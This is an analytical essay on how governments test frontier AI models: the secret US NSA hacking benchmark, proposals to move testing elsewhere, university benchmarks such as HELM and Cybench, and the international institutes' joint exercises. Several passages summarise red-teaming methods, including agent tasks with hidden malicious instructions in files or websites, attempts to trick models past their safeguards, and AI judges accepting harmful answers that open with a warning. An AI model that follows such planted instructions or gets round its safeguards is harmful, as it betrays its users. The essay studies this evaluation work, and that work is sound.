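A White House official said in early August that the agencies had met the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But on 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta went to Washington to review what *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) called the current draft. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unpublished but not classified. In September, CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still not public.

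Finishing a framework is also much easier than running tests under it. Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully working.

The government had reviewed several models before the deadline. It worked with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model that month. These reviews show that companies were willing to cooperate, but they can't be credited to the new benchmark, because the US institute already had testing agreements with both companies.

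The government's most drastic step that summer does not seem to have relied on the benchmark either. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The classified tests were not yet running, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reported that another company had apparently tipped off the department about a loophole in the models' safeguards. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute.

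### Who did the technical work

No public document names the people who built the benchmark. Two of the three lead agencies, CISA and the Treasury, were poorly placed to build it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the order, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA also lacked access to Mythos Preview in April. The Treasury understood threats to banks but had little experience of testing AI. The order gave none of the agencies extra money or staff for the benchmark. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear what resources the technical work would have and which organisations should do it.

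That leaves the NSA, the US institute and outside companies as the most likely builders. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Reuters wrote in October that the institute played a role in the new framework. Irregular, a security company that was called Pattern Labs when it worked with the UK institute, released its own test of hacking skills, such as getting into a restricted network, in late June. An agency in a hurry could have bought or adapted a test like that.

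The institute also contributed to other subjects partly through companies. The DualChem chemistry questions came from Scale AI, and FedScoop reported that they were meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model was in chemistry. The Energy laboratories also have chemistry experts, but by 2026 private firms had become another serious source of test material.

If the NSA did build the benchmark alone, it would be evidence that a security agency could do such work in 2026 without the safety community. It would be much weaker evidence about 2023, when there were few public tests to copy and the agency had far less experience with frontier models.

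### The publishing stop and the move towards the White House

In June, White House officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the US institute to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while the administration put the order into effect. The institute could keep testing and share its results inside the government.

Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the agency and the institute work together and to allow publication where possible. He cited the institute's reports on DeepSeek as an example of useful public work because they had warned companies about security flaws in the Chinese models.

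In August the White House told developers that the new programme would not cover open-weight models, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. The institute may still test DeepSeek's models, which are open-weight, but the public now gets no information about their capabilities from its reports or the new programme.

The White House was meanwhile taking a larger role in running the institute. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to have three of the institute's senior officials report to the two men. A White House official attributed this to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials at the institute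 were reporting informally to a White House office.

Critics feared that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the AI industry, according to ABC News. Others thought the change could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. The arrangement suggests that the administration still valued the institute's people after giving the NSA its new role. If the security agencies could have done everything themselves, the administration would have had less reason to bring the institute's officials closer. But the White House may have wanted control of the institute more than its expertise.

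The two bodies kept working together. In October the NSA's centre, by then called the Super Intelligence Security Center, and the institute jointly published advice for organisations on handling AI-related incidents, according to NSA (2026).

### What secrecy hides

In September, a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of government records about the framework, with nearly all the text blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part in the discussions.

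There are good reasons to keep the test questions private, and a precise account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But outsiders need to know how the testers drew out those skills, because the method can determine the result. When the UK institute raised its token budget, its estimate of the longest cyber task the best models could complete rose from about two hours to about 14. If the NSA's threshold were eight hours, the same models would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one, and nobody outside the programme knows which kind of test the agency runs.

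Developers may not know either. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours lighter regulation of technology, complained that a company could decline to take part but could not see or contest the benchmark used to label its model. The objection applies mainly to released models, because the NSA would normally need access to an unreleased model to label it, and the developer can refuse.

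### Proposals to move the testing elsewhere

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), Liu proposed a larger role for FFRDCs. She objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Under her plan the Defense Department would appoint FFRDCs as independent assessors, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She named centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University.

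These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu conceded that an extra assessor would add time and cost. If handing over the model and writing the report took ten days of a 30-day review, 20 would be left for testing.

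An FFRDC would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would be paying the FFRDC to check its own agency's work. Experience in AI and cybersecurity also does not guarantee skill in elicitation. *OCCULT* suggests that MITRE had some relevant staff by 2025, but each centre would have to show that it could get a model's best performance, perhaps by repeating a test that an experienced team had already run.

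Some members of Congress would prefer the Energy Department to run AI testing. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the department. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described compulsory testing before release only as a proposal in bills.

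The bill would solve the problem of access, which companies can now grant or refuse under the voluntary American system. The laboratories could also test for nuclear and other risks in the same secure buildings. One objection is that the Department of Energy has much less public experience with loss of control, which its 2024 agreement left to the Commerce Department. Another is that some laboratories have become partners of the companies they would be testing, as Los Alamos has with OpenAI.

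Bringing more unreleased models into the laboratories would also create a security problem. CSIS warned that a hacker who broke into a laboratory to steal a company's AI secrets might appear to be spying on nuclear weapons, which could provoke a much stronger American response. The laboratories keep their classified weapons systems on closed networks, but much of their other research runs on less protected ones.

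Even with compulsory access, the department's laboratories would have to train their own scientists in elicitation, hire contractors or recruit from the AI companies and the safety community to build a frontier AI team.

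## University machine learning groups as an alternative

The Energy Department's laboratories and the security agencies had experts on weapons and hacking, but few people who knew frontier models well. Universities had thousands of machine learning researchers, and by 2023 some of them had been testing language models for years. But they had mostly designed their tests to compare models fairly rather than to find the worst a model could do.

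### What universities had built by 2023

The best-known academic test of knowledge, usually called MMLU, came from a group led by a doctoral student at Berkeley. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical exams. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, and its three smaller versions did no better than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%.

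AI companies soon used MMLU to test their own models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind reported a score of 67.6% for its Chinchilla model, above an expert forecast of 63.4% for June 2023. MMLU includes questions on genetics and computer security, but a good score on them shows only that a model has textbook knowledge.

Stanford's HELM was a much bigger project. Developers had been choosing their own tests, so their results were hard to compare. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on the same 42 "scenarios", such as summarising news articles or answering questions about a story. Each scenario is a list of inputs, most of them with reference answers. HELM's software usually builds a prompt from a short instruction, up to five worked examples and the new input. It sends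 the prompt to the model and scores the reply.

For 16 core scenarios, the team measured accuracy and, where possible, six other qualities. These included calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and robustness (whether small changes such as typing errors make its answers worse). In one case, the accuracy of a large model from Microsoft and Nvidia on questions about stories fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the team altered the text.

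The whole exercise took 4,939 runs. It cost $38,001 at the companies' prices and used about 19,500 hours on graphics processors for the open models. At $2 an hour, the total would be about $77,000, less than half the top salary at the UK institute. A university could therefore afford this kind of testing.

Academics also studied adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a model fail. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) drew on years of such research on text and speech systems, and this was the academic work closest to the institutes' tests of safeguards.

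### What HELM left out

HELM tested models by sending them text and scoring their replies. The models had no tools and could not work through a long task step by step, so HELM could not show whether they could break into a computer. For misuse, the team tested whether models could write convincing disinformation, and listed spam and fraud among the gaps in its coverage. The team did not test how much a model could help a trained biologist or hacker.

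Liang and colleagues also kept their prompts simple on purpose, to see how models responded to ordinary requests, and acknowledged that more sophisticated prompting would certainly produce stronger results. In their own data, Meta's largest OPT model scored 79.1% on a common-sense test when the software presented each possible answer separately, but 30.2% when it listed the answers together. Either format can be used to compare models fairly, but evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities have to find the one that works best.

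HELM included three closed models because Anthropic and Microsoft gave the team access. But the team could not get access to Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher, two of the most important models of the time. The team also had no role in deciding when a company released a model.

### Authors with ties to the safety community

Some of these academics also belonged to the AI safety community. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, had fellowships from the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, and Open Philanthropy. He went on to run the Center for AI Safety, which became a partner of the British taskforce. Collin Burns, the second author, was the alignment researcher whom the Commerce Department briefly chose to direct the US institute in 2026. David Krueger, who commented on the MMLU paper, later joined the taskforce.

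HELM is better evidence of what universities could do without the safety community. Google was its main funder, and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures also supported it. Most of the computing came from a network of universities and companies.

A counterfactual estimate depends on how it counts people like Hendrycks. Suppose 20 university researchers could have tested a frontier model in 2023, and eight of them had money from safety funders. Removing all eight leaves 12, but if five of them would have done similar work on public grants, 17 would remain. The National Science Foundation was already paying Hendrycks, so he might have been one of the five. An estimate should give both figures, and should not count MMLU both as the community's contribution and as proof that universities could have managed without the community.

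### How governments employed academics

The British taskforce mostly used academics as individuals. Yarin Gal, for example, kept his Oxford post while he was research director. No university was among the taskforce's 11 partner organisations in October 2023 or its seven early contracted suppliers. The US institute brought in Rob Reich of Stanford as a senior adviser, and NIST later offered guest research posts.

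The table compares four ways of using academics. The entries are rough judgements.

| Route | Speed | Continuity | Security clearance | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time director | Fast | Depends on one person | Possible | Company money for the director's university group |
| Secondment | Moderate | Ends on a fixed date | Possible | Loyalty to the university |
| Grant | Slow | Often several years | Unusual | Company money, pressure to publish |
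| Contract | Fast for small jobs | Ends with the job | Possible for named staff | Hope of another contract |

Part-time posts are better suited to setting research direction than to running tests, because a professor who works one day a week can give only two days to a two-week test.

Grants are better for developing new methods. In October 2026 UKRI, Britain's public research funder, announced 20 new AI fellows whose subjects range from personalised medicine to nuclear safety. Fellowships like these build a country's expertise, but a government can't use them to get a particular model tested at short notice.

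Companies would still have influence if the work moved to a university. Google helped pay for HELM, and several developers supplied free credits for testing their own models. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge held the title "DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning" when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in September 2023, though he said he was speaking independently (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Such ties don't show that a researcher is biased, but a government should ask about them as it would ask about a tester's links to effective altruism.

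### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had a national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, when ministers announced the taskforce in April 2023. Five universities and a public research council founded it in 2015 to work on data science, and it added AI to its remit in 2017, according to The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*.

Critics said that the Turing had missed the rise of large language models. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) quotes a report from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, which found that the Turing's latest AI strategy barely mentioned these models. The same passage also criticised Cambridge University and the government for this. Martin Goodson, then at the Royal Statistical Society, called the Turing "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK".

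Sir Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, called the think tank's comments "ill-informed" in Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*. He said the Turing had worked successfully with industry and public bodies and could draw on experts across the country to advise the government.

The way universities ran the Turing was another problem. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) called the governance structure a "hindrance" to the institute's national role, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’*. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked with the Turing, agreed in *Ten years of Turing* (2025) that the original arrangement was "exclusive, and fragmented at same time", but he also blamed the government for undermining the researchers' independence. After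 the review, EPSRC still gave the Turing £100 million over five years, which the Alan Turing Institute (2024) took as an endorsement of its vision.

These criticisms do not fully explain why ministers built a new team, because the think tank's report and the review both came after they announced it. A more likely reason is that they wanted control over it. The Turing was a charity with its own trustees and university partners, whereas Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister. It was also about to change leaders. Smith was due to leave in September 2023, and his successor, Jean Innes, was still "incoming" when she appeared with Hogarth before the Lords committee that month.

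Later events show how hard the Turing was to redirect. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told it to close most of its research programmes and focus on defence and national security (UnHerd, 2025). Innes resigned that September (Times Higher Education, *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*). In April 2026 UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" at the Turing but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". A follow-up review in November found "positive progress" (Times Higher Education, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*, 2026).

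That was 16 months after Kyle's letter. A testing team at the Turing could probably have started sooner, because ministers would have been offering new money instead of closing people's projects. The Turing's universities could have supplied researchers, and its engineers could have built software. But the team would still have had to hire people who knew frontier models, without direct access to the prime minister.

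The government has continued to fund the separate team, promising the AI Security Institute another £120 million in October 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. By comparison, the Alan Turing Institute's core grant averages £20 million a year.

### The size of the academic pool

North American universities reported 2,198 computing doctorates for the academic year 2024–25, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Inside Higher Ed reported that 28% of new doctorates in an earlier survey specialised in AI or machine learning. If that share still held, about 615 of the 2024–25 doctorates were in those fields. The true number is probably higher, since the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) put the survey's average response rate in the United States at 73%.

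The US institute can hire only citizens, which rules out most of these graduates. Among graduates whose status the universities knew, about 36% were residents. Applying that share to the 615 leaves about 225 people, some of whom are permanent residents or Canadians. Ten recruits would be more than 4% of this group. According to the Computing Research Association, 2.9% of new computing PhDs from American universities went into government of any kind and 62% went into industry, counting only those whose jobs were known. To hire ten, the institute would have to attract these graduates at a higher rate than the whole public sector usually attracts computing PhDs.

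Students are a larger pool. The same universities had about 19,000 doctoral students in computing, and perhaps 5,300 of them worked on AI, if the 28% share also applied to them. That is many times the size of the technical AI safety field in 2022. But most of these AI students work on subjects such as robot vision or the theory of learning, and would need months of practice with frontier models before they could test them well. The supply may also shrink, because new enrolments in computer science doctorates fell by 15% in 2025 at the departments the association tracks over time.

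The UK institute can hire foreign researchers for technical jobs, so it can recruit from much more of this pool, although most foreign researchers still cannot do work that needs high clearance.

### Publishing, computing power and access

Academics build careers on published work, and secret tests give them little to publish. HELM's team released every prompt and reply so that others could check the results. That openness also lets a developer train a model on the test. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models deliberately trained on the test questions from all ten scenarios of HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM. A private set of questions avoids this problem, but a doctoral student who spends a year writing one may have no paper to show for it. Governments could help by letting students publish their methods while keeping the questions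 secret.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle for some research than for testing. Universities could afford to run HELM, but they cannot afford to train a large model. Few academics in 2023 had therefore trained a frontier model, so most lacked a developer's inside knowledge. Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, reported that Britain was backing university laboratories because it could not match the technology companies' spending.

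Lack of access to models seems to have held universities back more than lack of ability. Once Anthropic gave the HELM team access to its closed model, they tested it in the same way as the others. By August 2024, Stanford researchers had also produced *Cybench* (2024), a set of hacking challenges that filled HELM's gap on agents. The US institute later used it to test the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Stanford researchers broke each task into smaller steps to show how far a model got before it failed. They also did the kind of elicitation work the institutes needed, comparing four ways of letting the agent use a computer for the two best of the eight models they tested.

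Outside users could already try all eight models. The university had written the test, but only the government had the agreement needed to run it on Sonnet before release. *Cybench* also came out six months after Britain announced that it was testing unreleased models, so it is better evidence that academics could have built such tests by late 2024 than that they could have in 2023.

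## Testing institutes in other countries and where their staff came from

Several governments built their testing institutes mainly from existing public bodies. These institutes are the closest real examples of testing without heavy recruitment from the AI safety community. None of the national institutes described here seems to have announced a pre-release test of a frontier model. Britain was doing such tests by February 2024, and the United States by October 2024.

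### Institutes built from existing bodies

| Place | Opened | Host | Staff | Money | Main source of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | 31, some with other posts | ¥380 million supplementary budget | IPA, ministries and a state research institute |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Not stated | $50 million for the whole centre | The centre's researchers |
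| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | 8 at first, about 30 planned | Not stated | ETRI |
| Canada | November 2024 | Split between two research bodies | Not stated | C$50 million over five years | Universities and government researchers |
| France | January 2025 | Four existing bodies | Not stated | Not stated | The four bodies |

Japan's arrangement was the closest to the American one. Its institute opened inside IPA, a government technology agency, on 14 February 2024, according to METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). The director, Akiko Murakami, is a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo. One deputy, Kenji Hiramoto, started at the technology company NTT Data and later advised the government on its computer systems. The other, Hideyuki Teraoka, came from the telecommunications ministry and the government's cybersecurity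 centre. Their careers, as listed by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), include no work on testing frontier models.

The 31 staff listed for the Japanese institute in a table from Japan's Cabinet Office include people who also held posts at IPA or RIKEN, a state research institute. If 20 of the 31 gave the institute half their time, the total would be equivalent to 21 full-time staff. The same table lists more than 200 staff for the British institute, 90 of them specialists, and an initial budget of £100 million, or about ¥20 billion. At that exchange rate, Japan's ¥380 million was worth £1.9 million. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the Japanese figure is a supplementary budget and the British figure is a start-up fund. But £1.9 million is still only about 3% of the British institute's annual £66 million.

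In the table, Japanese officials also listed Britain's hires from Google and OpenAI and its privileged access to leading models as advantages. They listed guides to evaluating AI safety and to red-teaming among their own institute's main achievements. Such guides help companies test their own products but contain no findings about what a particular model can do.

South Korea relied even more heavily on one existing body. ETRI lent the new institute eight people, and the institute planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, which also described a staff shortage. An earlier plan was to add about 20 new employees to ten from ETRI, so outside recruits might have become the majority later. Kim, the first director, came from the information security department of Seoul Women's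 University. He stressed that the institute was not a regulator and would help Korean companies sell abroad.

Singapore's government designated an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute. The centre's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the change to 22 May 2024. According to the centre, its $50 million grant started in October 2022, more than a year before Britain opened the first AI safety institute, and also pays for research on other "trust technologies". The total therefore doesn't show how much Singapore spends on testing frontier models.

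INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation and security, brings together four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computing research institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. According to Campus France, this required no new legal structure. LNE resembles NIST. By its own account, it had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had completed over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robots (LNE, 2025). Few of those systems can have been frontier language models, which hardly existed for most of that time.

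Canada's institute mostly funds research. Its budget was $50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The Logic reported that $27 million of this went to CIFAR, a research organisation, partly to help AI institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal hire safety scientists. The National Research Council runs the government's own projects. The CIFAR programme started with known and emerging risks and set aside the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to Lowey's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025).

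Canada is an imperfect example of a country without the safety community, however, because Yoshua Bengio is a member. He founded the Montreal institute, publicly supported the launch and called for "robust safety guarantees" for frontier models.

The European Union's AI Office, set up within the European Commission in 2024, differs from the testing institutes in that it enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission does not seem to have published a breakdown of where the office's technical staff came from. Some may have come from the safety community, but without a count, the office cannot be used as an example of testing with or without such recruits.

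China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. It links existing universities and research institutes and does not belong to the international network of testing institutes. Its members may have been testing models under their own names for years before it was founded, so the founding date is a poor guide to when their testing began.

Founding dates can be misleading in the other countries too. France, Canada, South Korea and Japan all took part in a joint test whose first results came out on 10 February 2025. France's institute, INESIA, had opened only ten days earlier, so existing French bodies had evidently started the work before then. The Canadian and South Korean institutes had been open for about three months, and Japan's for almost a year. The test was much easier to arrange than one on an unreleased model.

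### The first joint test, 2024

The international network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Before its first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the exercise as a way to compare methods. The tests were public and mostly too easy for the model.

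One test was a set of school maths problems. The American and Singaporean teams gave the model the same eight worked examples, but their first scores were 96.4% and 89.9%, so Singapore's error rate was almost three times as high. The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software picked out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

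The second test asked questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. Its measure, the F1 score, combines precision (*P*), the share of words in the model's answer that match the reference answer, with recall (*R*), the share of the reference answer that the model supplies:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the reference answer has four words and the model gives those four plus two more, precision is 67%, recall is 100% and F1 is 80%.

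| Institute | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four worked examples | 77.5 |
| Britain | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |

The three institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how much the prompts mattered, and the American team spent extra time improving its own. The British team, the most experienced of the three, got the lowest score because of these differences, so a low score in this exercise is not a sign of a weak team.

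The Americans also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages, 2025

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

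On average, native speakers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, especially against tricks, but English did worse than several other languages on privacy. These differences are only indicative, because most results came from a single run and few people checked each language.

The exercise also tested whether another AI model could replace the human judges. In Japanese, the AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers, which would be about 132 disagreements across the full set of 699 prompts. The AI judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help.

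Local knowledge mattered as well as language. The Canadian team evaluated Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poems, but that copyright had expired in Canada, so the request was legal there. An experienced tester of frontier models could easily have missed this.

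### Testing agents, 2025

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks.

In Singapore's part, the agents used simulated tools to do 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly harmful. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file or website that contained a hidden malicious instruction. The larger model passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

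These figures measure both safety and competence. Agents failed innocent tasks if they refused them and, in some cases, if they could not use their tools. The Canadian team's findings in Farsi show how mixing the two can make agents look safer than they are. Agents often started a harmful task in Farsi but could not finish it, though they completed it in English. They were less competent in Farsi, not more cautious, so the team expected them to become less safe as they improved.

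AI judges also did worse than in the previous exercise. They disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The two exercises are not directly comparable because the models and tasks had changed, but judging a long series of actions is plausibly harder than judging one answer.

The British institute, the EU's AI Office and an Australian team ran the cyber tests, which gave two open-weight models 119 hacking challenges, 40 of them from Cybench. In the standard set-up, each model had ten attempts at each challenge. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Some of Australia's researchers for the network's language exercise came from Data61, a unit of the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

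Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million barely changed the success rate of these two models. But a guideline based on them alone would have been out of date by July 2026, when the British institute found 2.5 million tokens far too few for the best models.

Faulty test environments were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of trouble, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one challenge, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file that did not exist. The written report is also inconsistent. Its main analysis found that more randomness in a model's output lowered the results of "Model E", but its recommendations attribute the drop to "Model F".

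### How far the other countries tested independently

These exercises show that by 2025 staff from universities, science agencies and measurement laboratories could run and analyse tests of AI agents, though with help from the two institutes that had recruited from the safety community. The cyber tests used Britain's statistical software and an American version of Cybench, with model code that the British institute suggested.

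Some of the fraud and leakage tasks also had links to the community. Seah and colleagues list 158 tasks by source, slightly more than the 156 they report using. Of these, 36 (23%) came from AgentHarm and HarmBench, two collections that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote. Yarin Gal, the British institute's first research director, also worked on AgentHarm. The other tasks came from elsewhere, including ten that Kenya wrote for the exercise. Singapore ran the tasks on a different toolkit, Moonshot. Without the community's contribution, this part of the exercise would have been smaller but probably would still have gone ahead.

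Membership of the network is also a poor measure of capacity. The United States helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the next two, although it had a stronger technical team than most of the countries that did.

### Why these institutes tested less deeply

Small budgets, rather than a lack of hires from the safety community, may explain why the other institutes did little testing for dangerous abilities, especially in Japan. Budget is a weaker explanation for Canada, whose C$10 million a year was worth about US$7 million, not far below the American institute's $10 million. Canada spent its money differently. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the CIFAR programme awarded $2.4 million for research in 2025.

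Access to models could explain more. The first two joint exercises and the cyber tests all used open-weight models, so the testers needed no agreement with a developer. Most leading developers are American, and distance from them may make such agreements harder to get. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because France has its own developer, Mistral.

The institutes also had different aims. South Korea wanted to support its companies, Singapore was developing trust technologies, and Canada was building a research community. Governments with these aims had little reason to hire someone who specialised in getting a model to hack a network. The lack of such recruits may therefore have resulted from these aims, rather than being the reason the governments did not test more.

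The best available comparison is between the American and Singaporean teams in the 2024 pilot. Both tested the same model on the same maths problems during the same few weeks, and neither needed a developer's permission. These shared conditions remove most of the differences in access, distance and purpose, but not in money or team size. The Singaporean team, based in a university centre, began 6.5 percentage points behind the American team and finished 0.2 points behind after the institutes had compared their work.

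That result suggests that people from an existing public body could correct a serious error within weeks with help from experienced teams. It does not show how long they would have needed alone, or that they could have tested whether a model helps with biological weapons, since the task was school mathematics. The comparison also could not show whether the reputations of the safety community's recruits helped the American and British institutes get unreleased models, because every team used the same public model.

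Japan and the United States can also be compared. Both governments chose their institute's first director in February 2024 and placed the institute inside an existing agency, and each institute ended up with about 30 staff. The American team, which included Paul Christiano, tested an unreleased Claude model that autumn, while Japan's institute mainly published guides. But the Americans also had more money and were much closer to the developers, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of staff than the pilot is.

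### Testing in 2026

The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its members have since worked mainly on shared methods. They finished their first guide to good practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide gives outside testers advice on elicitation and other subjects.

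The members also published papers on unsettled questions. France's institute advised testers with few resources to first identify which results would change a decision, and to run light tests before committing to deeper ones. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details about weapons and cyberattacks.

South Korea and Singapore ran a joint test without the rest of the network to see whether agents leak private data during ordinary work such as customer service, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that about 30 Japanese and Korean researchers and engineers held their institutes' first joint technical workshop in October 2026. The Korean side presented its work on red-teaming models that handle more than text.

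Japan has become more concerned about dangerous AI abilities. Its government planned to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). That would raise the total from 31 to about 62 people, still well below the British institute's technical staff alone. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that a draft revision of the national AI plan in June 2026 responded to the risk of cyberattacks using models such as Claude Mythos and promised closer work with foreign agencies and AI developers.

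By November Japan was planning to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. The data would help Japan fix weaknesses that a model had found, but would not let its institute test the model. The other countries have caught up somewhat in methods and tools, but the public record shows much less progress on access to unreleased models.

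## How recruits' backgrounds affected what was tested

In Britain, the United States and other countries, it is hard to separate the influence of the staff from the aims of the government that hired them. Recruits who worried about losing control of AI may have persuaded their governments to test for that risk, or the governments may have hired them because they already wanted those tests. The journalists who traced the British taskforce's ties to effective altruism did not try to separate the two explanations.

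The evidence suggests that recruits' backgrounds mattered most for research on loss of control and alignment, and much less for tests of cyberattacks and weapons, which security agencies also wanted.

### How background can shape an agenda

Hiring is the simplest way for a research leader to change what a team tests without changing its official priorities, because people tend to recognise talent in fields they know. The UK institute advertised for a *Research Engineer* on its societal impacts team, ideally with a specialism in a field such as economics, cognitive science, criminology or AI safety. Criminologists and safety researchers could both be hired under that description, but they would probably design different tests.

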